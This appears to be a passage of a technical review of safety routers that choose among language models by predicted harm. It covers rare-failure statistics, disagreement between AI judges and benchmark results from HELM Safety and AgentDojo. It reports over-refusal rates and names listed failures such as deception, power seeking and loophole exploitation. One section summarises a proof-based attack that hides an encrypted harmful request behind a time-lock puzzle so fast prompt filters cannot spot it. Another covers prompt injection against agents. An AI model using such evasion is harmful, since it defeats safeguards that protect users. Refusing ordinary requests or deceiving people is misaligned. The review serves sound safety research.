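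Suppose ten models all have a true harm rate of 10% and fail independently, and a researcher tests each on 100 requests. By chance, the lowest observed rate will typically be between 5% and 6%. If the researcher uses that rate as the baseline, a router that lowers the true harm rate to 8% will appear to increase harm.

Shihab and colleagues prove that choosing the fixed model on the test data biases routing comparisons in this direction. Their proof is for accuracy, and it carries over to harm in three steps:

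1. On any test sample, the lowest observed harm rate is no higher than the observed rate of the truly safest model, because that model is among the candidates.
2. Over many samples, the safest model's observed rate averages out to its true rate.
3. So the lowest observed rate is, on average, at or below the true rate of the safest model.

The perfect router's observed rate has no such bias, because nobody selects it from a list of candidates. Measured headroom therefore tends to be slightly below true headroom. This is consistent with the example with two copies, because true headroom itself overstates what a router can gain, and choosing the baseline in hindsight makes the measured figure somewhat smaller. Chance matters more when researchers estimate the best single bet for each request, because they may have only a few answers to work from. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) criticises earlier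 estimates of this kind for using biased averages and applies a correction.

The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Smith and Winkler found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, and the pattern held after they corrected their simulated numbers (Smith and Winkler, 2007). For safety routers, Bhatti and Vaddina measured an advantage of 0.3 to 11.3 points of harm for the model chosen in hindsight, depending on the pool and how they split the data, though not all of this advantage is due to the curse.

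The simplest remedy is to choose the fixed model on one half of the data and compare on the other. For researchers who can't spare the data, Shihab and colleagues derive confidence intervals that account for choosing and comparing on the same data. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual interval for the headroom of eight models ran from 6.6 to 13.6 points, and the corrected one from 1.6 to 18.1. The same caution applies when a researcher tries many routers and reports the best one. When Shihab and colleagues accounted for the choice among eleven policies, including the eight fixed models, they could not establish on any of four benchmarks that the best policy beat the best fixed model.

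### Why AUROC alone does not decide the matter

Even when the scores of different models are comparable, which a high AUROC does not ensure, their shape affects how well a router does.

Suppose a router picks the model with the lowest score, and the scores separate failures from non-failures with an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose also that the scores for failures and for non-failures each follow a bell curve, the same for all models, and that scores are independent between models. If one of two models would fail, the router picks it 20% of the time by the definition of AUROC, whatever the widths of the curves. If one of three models would fail, the widths matter. The router picks the failing model about 4.5% of the time if the curve for failures is a quarter as wide as the curve for non-failures, and about 16% of the time if it is four times as wide, because a wide curve gives some failures very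 low scores.

Bhatti and Vaddina ran a simulation of this kind for pools of three models, holding AUROC at 0.80 and varying only the ratio of the widths. The router's harm rate ranged from 0.0095 lower to 0.0548 higher than that of the fixed model chosen in hindsight. At equal widths, raising AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered harm by 0.027, less than half of that range. Using a fixed model chosen in advance as the baseline would lower all these differences by the same amount. This would change the point at which the router starts to do less harm than the baseline, but the range would still be 0.064. Bhatti and Vaddina give no confidence interval, and results varied widely from pool to pool.

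So there is no single AUROC that a safety router needs. In another simulation by Bhatti and Vaddina, with pools of two models, a router that always picked the model with the lowest score needed an AUROC of about 0.90 to match the fixed model chosen in hindsight and 0.79 to match the one chosen in advance. Shrinking the predictions toward each model's average lowered the 0.79 to 0.63.

### A limit on what a fast reader can detect

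The discussion so far has assumed that nobody writes requests to be misjudged. An attacker, however, can write a request that anything reading it quickly will misjudge. A prompt filter reads a request and either blocks it or passes it on to the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no fast prompt filter can stop such attacks.

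Their main theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
- The filter's developers can query the model in training, but the filter has no full access to the model's internals when it is in use.
- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

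The attack hides a harmful request inside an innocent one. A program that generates text uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker encrypts the harmful request, locks the key in a puzzle, and uses the encrypted request and the puzzle in place of the random numbers. Because both look random, the resulting text looks like an innocent prompt. The model recovers the encrypted request and the puzzle from the text, solves the puzzle to get the key, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

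The puzzle in their construction requires the solver to square a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before. The attacker made n by multiplying two primes, and anyone who knows these primes can use a shortcut.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but no ordinary chatbot decodes its prompts this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that in cryptography, attacks that first looked artificial have often become real. That is a fair warning, though the theorem doesn't show how often prompt filters fail on the models people use today. The paper also proves a separate result about filters that check the answer.

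Ball and colleagues do not discuss routers, so what follows is an inference from their theorem. A risk gate that is much faster than the usual model is a prompt filter that sends requests elsewhere rather than blocking them. If the usual model were of the kind they construct, the gate would have to treat disguised requests almost exactly like innocent ones, so if it let nearly all innocent requests through to that model, it would let nearly all the disguised ones through too. A failure-predicting router would face the same limit, because its choice is also a quick computation on the prompt. It could keep disguised requests away from the vulnerable model only by sending that model few innocent requests as well, and a developer could achieve the same by removing the model from the pool. This limit does not apply to a router that can use as much computing time as the model, or to undisguised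 requests, such as the question about cleaning products.

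## How rare safety failures are and how visible they are in the prompt

A developer has to see models fail before a router can learn which model to avoid on which requests. When failures are rare, seeing them requires very large tests.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a model answers 393 harmful requests, the number in the HELM Safety data, without a single failure. If its true harm rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1−p)³⁹³. By the usual convention, researchers rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. For small p, the largest value that remains is close to 3 divided by the number of prompts n, a shortcut known as the rule of three:

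$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{393} \approx 0.76\%$$

So a model with a perfect score on this test could still give 7,600 harmful answers to a million such requests.

Comparing two models takes far more prompts. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. For true harm rates p₁ and p₂, each model then needs about this many prompts:

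$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the squared sum is 7.85, the bracket is 0.002995 and the denominator is 0.000001, so the test needs roughly 23,500 prompts for each model. One model would fail about 24 times and the other about 47.

| True harm rates | Prompts needed per model |
| --- | --- |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
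| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

The formula assumes that each model gets its own prompts. Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed if they tend to fail together. In the best case, the worse model fails on every request that the safer one fails on, and about 7,850 prompts are enough. But then the safer model is at least as good on every request, so a router can't improve on always using it. If the models fail independently, sharing prompts saves almost none.

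A developer who wants to establish such a difference separately for fraud, poisons and malware needs a test of this size for each. Testing 44 models on 23,500 prompts means generating and judging over a million answers per topic. A router that predicts failures can work with less data if failures follow patterns in the wording that hold across topics.

### Harm rates on tests

On HELM Safety, by Bhatti and Vaddina's label, the safest of the 44 models gave harmful answers to 13 of the 393 requests (3.3%), and a model picked at random would do so on 34% on average. With 393 requests, a test at 80% power can distinguish a failure rate of 3.3% from one of about 8%, but not from 5%. The share of models that failed was below 15% on 108 requests and between 50% and 70% on 90 others.

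Smaller tests sometimes can't separate the best models. In three of the datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, each with 99 to 200 prompts, 16% to 40% of the models had no failures. By the rule of three, a model with no failures on 99 prompts could still have a harm rate of up to 3%, so choosing among these models on harm alone is a guess.

All these rates are for requests that researchers selected because they invite harm, and such requests are a small minority of ordinary traffic. If they make up one request in 500, a model that fails on 5% of them gives a harmful answer to 0.01% of all requests, which puts it in the last row of the table.

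Developers' own tests have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on tests built around cases that OpenAI's models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. On a test involving signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 27% to 93%. On a test of unhealthy emotional dependence, it rose from 51% to 98%. For eleven older categories, such as harassment and self-harm, the October version failed on 4% to 29% of cases. A router trained on harm labels from August would have steered distressed users away from a model that, by October, failed about 90% less often on the delusions test.

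A user's chance of getting a harmful answer also depends on how many times they try. If a model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, a user who sends it 50 times has a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repeated tries on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 160 prompts from an earlier study that had reported a 31% success rate with one answer per prompt. With 50 answers per prompt and a high randomness setting, at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts, although the two studies used different judges. A router that always sends the same request to the same model lets a persistent user make all 50 tries on that model.

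### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A small test yields more information if researchers replace the yes-or-no harm label with a probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a request produces a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability. A request that a model refused in testing may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

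Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants C and k depend on the model and the kind of request. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, so a developer can measure the trend on a small test and extend it. In this invented example, the developer has measured the first two rows and forecasts the rest:

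| One request in | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The method fits the line to the ten highest values in the test. The line's form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The forecast values also give the chance of at least one harmful answer during the deployment. That chance can be high even if the risk from each request is tiny. If each of 100,000 requests has a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

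Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests.

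Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific answer as a stand-in for harm in general. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were 75% accurate. The method also assumes that users send the same mix of requests as the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

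A developer can use an estimate within a factor of ten to judge whether to expect a rare failure after launch, but it is too coarse for choosing between two models with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. Elicitation probabilities might be more useful as training labels for a router, because if a model fails on a request 0.2% of the time, a single answer will almost always be labeled "harmless". Sampling 100 answers for every cell of the HELM table would mean generating 1.7 million answers.

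### False alarms

Rarity also weakens any flag that tries to predict failures. Take 100,000 requests, on 100 of which the usual model would fail, and a flag that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 other requests:

$$\frac{90}{90+999} \approx 8\%$$

Eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, although the flag itself is excellent by the standards of this field. If the scores for failures and non-failures follow bell curves of equal width, it has an AUROC of about 0.995. The same assumption shows what weaker predictors would achieve with 1% false alarms, again with one failure per 1,000 requests:

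| AUROC | Share of failures caught | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.995 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.65 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 1% | 0.1% |

The third row shows the average predictor in Bhatti and Vaddina's study. To catch 90% of failures, it would also have to flag about 77% of the harmless requests.

Whether a hit rate of 8% is good enough depends on what the service does with flagged requests. Blocking them would turn away 999 users to stop 90 harmful answers. Sending them to a fallback model that fails on 1% of them would leave about 11 harmful answers. With the 10 that the flag missed, the total would be about 21, down from 100. The 999 users would hardly notice if the fallback answered as well as the usual model. This is the best argument for risk gates, as long as the fallback is that good.

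### What a reader of the request can see

Failures also differ in when anyone could notice them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists ten common failures, and only one, complying with a jailbreak, always starts from a harmful request. Prompt injection arrives after the request. Privacy violations can start from a request for a stranger's address or from an ordinary question about a document. The other seven can follow an innocent request: flattering a user by agreeing with a mistaken belief, unsupported claims, deception, social bias, hidden uncertainty, power seeking, and exploiting a loophole in a task.

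When a request is openly harmful, a gate can look for the harm in the request itself. But all 393 HELM requests are harmful, so recognising the harm does not help predict which model will fail. Bhatti and Vaddina's word counts do carry some information about which model will fail, since their average AUROC is 0.65, compared with 0.505 when the same method is used on shuffled labels.

Bhatti and Vaddina also scored each request without using its text, by counting how many of the other 43 models had failed on it. This reached 0.799. A deployer couldn't use this score because it requires the other models' answers, but it shows that many models fail on the same requests. Predicting this shared difficulty from the text reached 0.651, about half the improvement over guessing. Even a perfect estimate of shared difficulty would help a router little, because a more difficult request raises every model's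 risk and leaves their order much the same.

Some failures are visible only in the answer. "When was this bridge built?" contains nothing for a gate to flag, yet a model may invent the date. OpenAI's addendum reports results on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The August version hallucinated at a rate of 49% and the October version at 52%, so the update that greatly improved the handling of distress did not reduce false claims. A router could learn that obscure questions are risky, or that a model is more likely to flatter a user who states a wrong belief, but finding out whether a particular answer is false requires reading it.

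Some safety failures depend on text that an agent reads after receiving the user's request. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how well a classifier could predict successful prompt injections at different points in an agent's work. From the user's request alone, its AUROC was 0.65. On a separate set of 872 runs, its AUROC was 0.72 just before the agent read the hostile text and 0.81 afterwards. When they held out both the user's tasks and the kinds of attack, the corresponding figures were 0.705 and 0.703, so seeing the hostile text did not improve prediction for unfamiliar attacks.

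They also describe how easily such a measurement can go wrong. In a first version, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.80 when the classifier could read the agent's first message. The classifier had learned to recognise which model was writing, which helped it predict harm because the models' harm rates ranged from 1% to 56%.

Long conversations raise a similar difficulty. Emotional dependence, for example, can build up over weeks of messages that each look harmless.

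### Judges that disagree

All of these figures rely on harm labels, which are less certain than the figures' decimal places suggest. The two AI judges in the HELM data agree on 82.8% of the answers, but most answers are harmless and easy to agree on. When one judge's labels are used to predict the other's, the AUROC is only 0.746. For yes-or-no predictions like these, AUROC is the average of two rates: how often the first judge agrees when the second calls an answer harmful, and how often it agrees when the second calls an answer harmless. For example, the figures would fit if the second judge called 30% of answers harmful and the first agreed on 54% of those and 95% of the rest.

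A developer who wants to deploy the safest single model would also choose a different one depending on the judge. The judges' rankings of the 44 models are broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (where 1 means identical), but their top fives have only three models in common.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can create a difference between equally safe models. Let α be a model's true harm rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured harm rate is, on average:

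$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, two systems each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it measures a harmful rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second system.

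A judge's errors distort comparisons between models more when harm is rare. For example, two models might give harmful answers to 0.1% and 0.2% of prompts. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would measure rates of 1.09% and 1.18%, and most of the answers it flagged would be harmless. Detecting the difference would take about 222,000 prompts per model, compared with 23,500 with a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.9% of the second model's harmless answers, that model would look slightly safer than the first, although it is less safe.

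Judges treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. A router trained on such labels would learn to avoid Claude 2.1 because of how it words its refusals. Other work finds that judges favour their own answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds known biases to test cases and finds that even recent large models remain susceptible. It also finds that training judges with these biases in mind removes only some of them.

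Adding prompts to a benchmark does not remove a judge's bias. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in a benchmark score into its sources. Variation between prompts and between repeated answers shrinks as the test grows, but a judge's general strictness or leniency affects every score alike. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, the choice of judge accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's score when a single judge scored one answer per question.

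Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another. When one randomly chosen judge did all the scoring, the top-ranked model differed from the whole panel's choice in 51% of repeated samples. Rotating the five judges across the answers, with the same number of judgments, reduced this to 20%. On MindEval, which uses simulated mental health conversations and a more specific scoring guide, the rate was 20% with a single judge and zero with rotation. These are quality scores on a scale, so the percentages may not apply to harm labels. Rotation cannot remove a bias that all five judges share. A router developer would have to use the same judge for every model's answer to a given request, since otherwise a strict judge could make one model look worse on that request.

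### What harm labels leave out

Harm labels don't record over-refusal, so a developer who sees only those labels doesn't know how often a model refuses harmless requests. The safest model in the HELM pool does so at 1.62 times the median rate. If the median model refuses 2% of harmless requests, this one refuses 3.2%, or about 12,000 more per million harmless requests. Halving a harm rate of 0.1% prevents 500 harmful answers per million. A service might still accept the extra refusals to prevent the worst harms.

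Some labels go further and reward refusal directly. For AIR-Bench, a test based on company policies and regulations, Bhatti and Vaddina count harm as one minus the judge's refusal score. This is reasonable only if complying would be harmful. The set of 160 "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues used includes "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be plainly acceptable for two. A router trained on such labels would learn to send questions about dating apps to whichever model refuses to answer them.

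Developers can add a second label for refusals of harmless requests, but judges agree even less on those. On HELM's test of over-refusal, the rank correlation between the two judges falls to 0.50, and only one model appears in both judges' top five.

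## Benchmark tests of routers against a single fixed model

*False Floors*, an October 2026 preprint by Bhatti and Vaddina of the company Quantiphi, is the most direct test of a failure-predicting router against a fixed model. They generated no new answers, because the HELM Safety table already has a harm label for each of 44 models on each of 393 requests. After a router picks a model for a request, they look up whether that model's stored answer was harmful.

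### How the comparison works

For the main comparison, Bhatti and Vaddina keep each of the seven request categories within one fold, so the five folds differ in size. For each held-out fold, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Draw two, three or five of the models at random as the pool, or take all 44.
2. On the other four folds, find the pool's least harmful model. This is the fixed model chosen in advance.
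3. On the same four folds, train the router and tune λ, the weight it gives to the individual request as opposed to each model's average risk.
4. On the held-out fold, look up the harm of the fixed model and of the router's picks.
5. On that fold, also find the model with the least harm. This is the fixed model chosen in hindsight.

Repeating this for the small pools, with 200 draws per pool size, gave 1,000 comparisons. They all reuse the same 393 requests, so they provide much less information than 1,000 independent tests would.

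### When the kind of request is new

The table shows average harm rates when the test categories are absent from the training data.

| Models in the pool | Fixed model chosen in hindsight | Fixed model chosen in advance | Tuned router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router slightly outperformed the model chosen in advance, by an average of 0.7 points in pools of two and 3.1 points in the full pool. It did not beat the model chosen in hindsight in any combination of pool and fold.

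However, the median difference between the router and the model chosen in advance is zero at every pool size. Bhatti and Vaddina examined this in a second run with 150 pools per size. In pools of two, the router gave every request to the model chosen in advance in 91.5% of cases. It did less harm than that model in 6.9% of cases, the same amount in 91.7%, and more in 1.4%. The average gain of 1.6 points in this run came entirely from the few cases in which the router sent at least one request to the other model.

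On unfamiliar categories, acting on individual predictions usually did more harm than ignoring them, so the tuning nearly always set λ to zero, which made the router use one model for everything. With 44 models, the router sends 59% of requests to a model other than the fixed one when λ is 1, and 0.3% when λ is 0.1.

That model is the one with the lowest average *predicted* risk, which is sometimes a better choice than the one with the lowest observed harm. Choosing by predicted risk instead of observed harm accounts for 98% of the router's average gain in pools of two and all of it in larger pools. With 44 models, the two rules disagreed in two folds (146 requests in total), where harm was 7.7 points lower with the router's choice. So the gain in the table's last row comes from choosing a single model differently in just two folds.

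The router's advantage also depends on which AI judge labels the answers. When Bhatti and Vaddina trained and scored the router on each judge's labels separately, its advantage in pools of two was 0.6 points under one judge and 0.9 under the other. In the full pool, the advantage fell from 3.1 points to zero under one judge and 1.0 under the other. The router still settled on one model under either judge. Bhatti and Vaddina add that using a separate λ for each pool, rather than one shared by all pools in a fold, leads to occasional switching and slightly less harm, so a different tuning rule might improve the results slightly with the same predictions.

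### The size of the hindsight advantage

The zero in the last row shows how unrealistic a hindsight baseline can be. The safest model failed on 3.3% of the full set, but in every fold at least one of the 44 models happened to have no failures. Even a perfect router could only tie with this baseline.

LLMRouterBench, the accuracy benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses a milder version that chooses one model in hindsight for the whole test set. Bhatti and Vaddina also applied it to the HELM data, where the hindsight advantage was 2.2 to 8.4 points with categories held out, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 points when they chose a new model for each fold.

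The hindsight advantage has two sources. Write h_j for model j's true harm rate on the kind of request in the test fold, ĥ_j for the rate observed there, and a for the model chosen in advance. Adding and subtracting the lowest true rate splits the expected advantage into two parts:

$$E[\hat h_a]-E[\min_j \hat h_j] \;=\; \underbrace{E[h_a]-\min_j h_j}_{\text{regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{\min_j h_j-E[\min_j \hat h_j]}_{\text{luck}}$$

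Regret is real harm: the model chosen in advance is worse on the new requests than another model in the pool. Luck is the optimizer's curse, which makes the lowest observed rate too low on average. Bhatti and Vaddina prove limits for both. With k models, n independent test requests and m independent training requests, luck is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

and regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2m}}+2\Delta$$

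where Δ is the largest difference between any model's true harm rates on the training and test requests. For 44 models and 79 test requests, the average size of a fold, the limit on luck is 15.5 points, so luck alone could in principle explain the whole 11.3-point advantage. But only regret grows when the requests change in kind, and the measurements suggest that it matters more. In pools of two, the advantage was 0.3 points when the researchers split the requests at random and 4.5 points when they held out categories. Under random splits, the model chosen in advance was not the best one on the test in 6% of cases, and it was then 4 points worse on average. With categories held out, these figures rose to 21% of cases and 20 points.

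This changes how to interpret the router's loss to the hindsight model. In many of these cases, another model was safer on the new category, but neither the developer nor the router could have learned this from the training data.

Much of the difference between the two kinds of split comes from copyright, which makes up 100 of the 393 requests. When Bhatti and Vaddina removed that category, the difference fell from 4.1 to 1.1 points. Declining to reproduce a protected text may be a different skill from declining to help with a crime, so a model that is good at one may not be good at the other. The result also depends on how the categories are assigned to folds. Over 200 random assignments, the advantage in pools of two averaged 3.7 points and mostly lay between 2.6 and 4.5, so the published figure is near the top of the range.

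### When the kind of request is familiar

Under random splits, the router has a lower harm rate than both fixed models. In pools of two, its rate is 2.4 points below that of the model chosen in hindsight, and so about 2.7 points below that of the model chosen in advance. Across all pool sizes, its lead over the hindsight model ranges from 1.5 to 3.6 points. Under these splits, it also sends requests to more than one model in most pools.

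The router can do this because it can learn the categories. If about 80 of the 100 copyright requests are in the training data, the classifiers learn which words indicate a copyright request and which models handle it badly. The router then recognises the other 20 and avoids those models. If the training data has no copyright requests, the classifiers can't learn either of these things.

Which of these results is more relevant to a deployer depends on the service. A company whose assistant gets much the same questions every month, and which can label every model's answers to a sample of them, is close to the random split. Bhatti and Vaddina say that routing is worthwhile in such a setting. A public chatbot that faces new jailbreaks and new topics is closer to the held-out categories. Most services probably lie in between, and the study does not test mixtures of familiar and new requests.

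### The accuracy needed and the accuracy reached

Bhatti and Vaddina replaced the predictions with artificial scores and raised the scores' AUROC until the router did no more harm than the fixed model. The table gives the AUROC the predictions would need to reach that point, with categories held out.

| Models in the pool | To match the hindsight model, λ = 1 | To match the model chosen in advance, λ = 1 | To match the model chosen in advance, with shrinkage |
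| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0.920 | 0.768 | 0.638 |
| 5 | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.631 |
| 44 | impossible | 0.684 | 0.617 |

The real predictors reached 0.651 with word counts and 0.690 with the largest encoder. In pools of two, three or five models, neither is accurate enough for a router that always picks the lowest score. In the full pool, the largest encoder exceeds the threshold by 0.006, while an encoder half that size falls short by 0.001. These margins mean little, because the threshold rose from 0.673 to 0.684 when the researchers corrected an error in how they computed the averages for shrinkage. They did not test a complete router built on the largest encoder.

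With shrinkage, even predictions based on word counts exceed the threshold in every row. This is consistent with the small average gains in the first table, but those gains came almost entirely from choosing a fixed model, so exceeding the threshold doesn't show that individual predictions are useful.

Other results in the study suggest that these thresholds are rough guides. With λ at 1, the real router for the full pool had a harm rate of 8.4%, below the 11.3% of the model chosen in advance, even though the router's AUROC of 0.651 was below the required 0.684. The two rates come from separate analyses, so the comparison isn't exact, but artificial scores evidently don't behave exactly like real ones. Under random splits, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.856, and the router beat the hindsight model in pools of two, although the requirement in the table is 0.898. The requirement must be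 lower when the requests are familiar, because the fixed model then gains less from hindsight.

### Seven datasets

To see whether HELM was a special case, Bhatti and Vaddina measured the hindsight advantage on other safety data. Before computing any results, they chose to include every dataset they had with at least five models tested on the same items and at least four groups of items to hold out. Six datasets qualified. They added AIR-Bench, the test based on policies and regulations, after writing down a prediction for it.

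The HELM Safety requests come from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table also includes HarmBench's own results, with requests grouped by the 16 attack methods used on the models. SORRY-Bench measures how often models comply with 44 types of unsafe request. XSTest measures over-refusal, and its 200 unsafe prompts appear in the table twice, once with HELM's AI judges and once with human labels. The comparison also uses 99 prompts about serious harms from SimpleSafetyTests.

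All figures are percentage points of harm, for pools of two models.

| Dataset | Models and items | Hindsight advantage, groups held out | Hindsight advantage, random split | 95% interval for the difference | Headroom over the model chosen in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Safety | 44 × 393 | 4.54 | 0.26 | 3.29 to 4.91 | 7.97 |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 × 44 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.98 | 1.92 |
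| AIR-Bench | 87 × 5,694 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.48 to 0.55 | 4.31 |
| HarmBench | 19 × 2,210 | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.23 | 6.17 |
| XSTest, AI judges | 44 × 200 | 0.44 | 0.22 | −0.13 to 0.35 | 0.84 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 44 × 99 | 0.64 | 0.74 | −0.41 to 0.47 | 1.06 |
| XSTest, human labels | 5 × 200 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.27 to 0.08 | 0.18 |

The difference between held-out groups and random splits is clearly above zero only in the first three rows, and HELM's is about eight times as large as the next largest. HarmBench passes a second test, added later by the researchers, that shuffles the group labels and checks whether the real groups give a larger hindsight advantage than the shuffled ones. In the last three rows, some models never failed, so there was little to gain from hindsight.

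On HELM, the hindsight advantage equals 57% of the headroom, so a router that captured half of what a perfect router could gain would still appear worse than the fixed model chosen in hindsight. The share is 12% on AIR-Bench and 3% on HarmBench, so comparing a router with the hindsight model would be nearly fair on those two benchmarks.

Bhatti and Vaddina could not explain these differences. They had predicted an advantage of at least 2 points on AIR-Bench but measured 0.5. They had also expected a larger advantage where the ranking of models changes more from group to group, but found no such relationship. On HarmBench, the safest model overall is not the safest under 14 of the 16 attack methods, yet choosing it in advance barely reduces safety. The seven datasets share some prompts and models, so they are not independent tests.

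These seven rows cover only the baseline and include no router, so the evidence about how well a safety router works still comes from HELM and AgentDojo. In the headroom column, HarmBench has 6.2 points for a router with perfect information about how each model will respond to each request. The study's figures imply a limit of about 1 point for a router that uses only the attack method. Most of the headroom on HarmBench therefore depends on details of the individual request, which are harder to learn than the method.

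### Agents that meet hostile instructions

In AgentDojo, an agent encounters the hostile instructions only after the router has chosen a model. The stored data contain each agent's complete run. If a router chooses a model before the run starts, its result in each scenario is one of these runs, so it cannot outperform a perfect router that picks the best one every time.

Bhatti and Vaddina found that a perfect router would be only slightly safer than the best fixed configuration (a model with or without an added defence). On the 478 scenarios that all 28 configurations had run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed once, the next safest configuration failed five times, and a perfect router would not have failed at all. On other subsets, a perfect router was at most 1.05 points better than the best fixed configuration. The gap was largest, at 1.8 points, when they chose the fixed configuration in advance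 from a pool of five and tested it on 949 scenarios. That configuration failed on 2.3% of them, while a perfect router would have failed on 0.5%. From this, they concluded that routing before the agent starts could gain at most about two points here.

A service that has a model as resistant as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in this test should simply use that model. The result is much less informative for other services, because a router can improve almost nothing when one model in the pool is nearly perfect. A useful test would need a pool of models that each have different weaknesses, and Bhatti and Vaddina found no suitable data for it. They tried a newer collection of attacks hidden in the skill files that agents load, where even the safest model failed in 26% of episodes. But only 38 scenarios had results for every model, and the predictor did no better than guessing, so they declared that test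 void.

The researchers also created a harder pool by removing the safest configurations from AgentDojo. Among the remaining 20, a perfect router had 5.0 points of headroom, and a real router did 2.9 points less harm than the model chosen in advance. This is the study's best result for routing on agents, but it isn't strong evidence, because the router won in only three of five folds and completed 6.5 points fewer tasks. The researchers also used the test results to choose which configurations to remove, and they consider the reduction in harm likely to be optimistic.

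Most of these results come from a single family of attacks, and the limit doesn't cover changing models in the middle of a run. Stored runs can't show what a second model would have done after taking over, because its first action may change the rest of the run. In *The Replay Gap*, which Bhatti and Vaddina cite, Gonuguntla (2026) made such switches in software tasks. The next action differed from the original run in about three quarters of the early switches, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued.

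### A gate on the same data

Bhatti and Vaddina also used the AgentDojo data to test something closer to a risk gate, which sent requests with a low predicted risk to a cheap model and the rest to the safe model they had chosen in advance. Of 96 versions of this gate, 16 did less harm on the held-out folds than the best mix of fixed models with the same planned budget, though by at most 0.5 points. Thirteen of the 16 also completed at least 70% of their tasks.

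Twelve of these 13 used the same cheap model, with different thresholds and prompts. This model had been trained to resist injected instructions, and it never failed in the folds on which the researchers compared it with the gates. Sending some of its requests to the "safe" model increased harm slightly, by 0.27 points, so a deployer would have done better to use the cheap model for everything.

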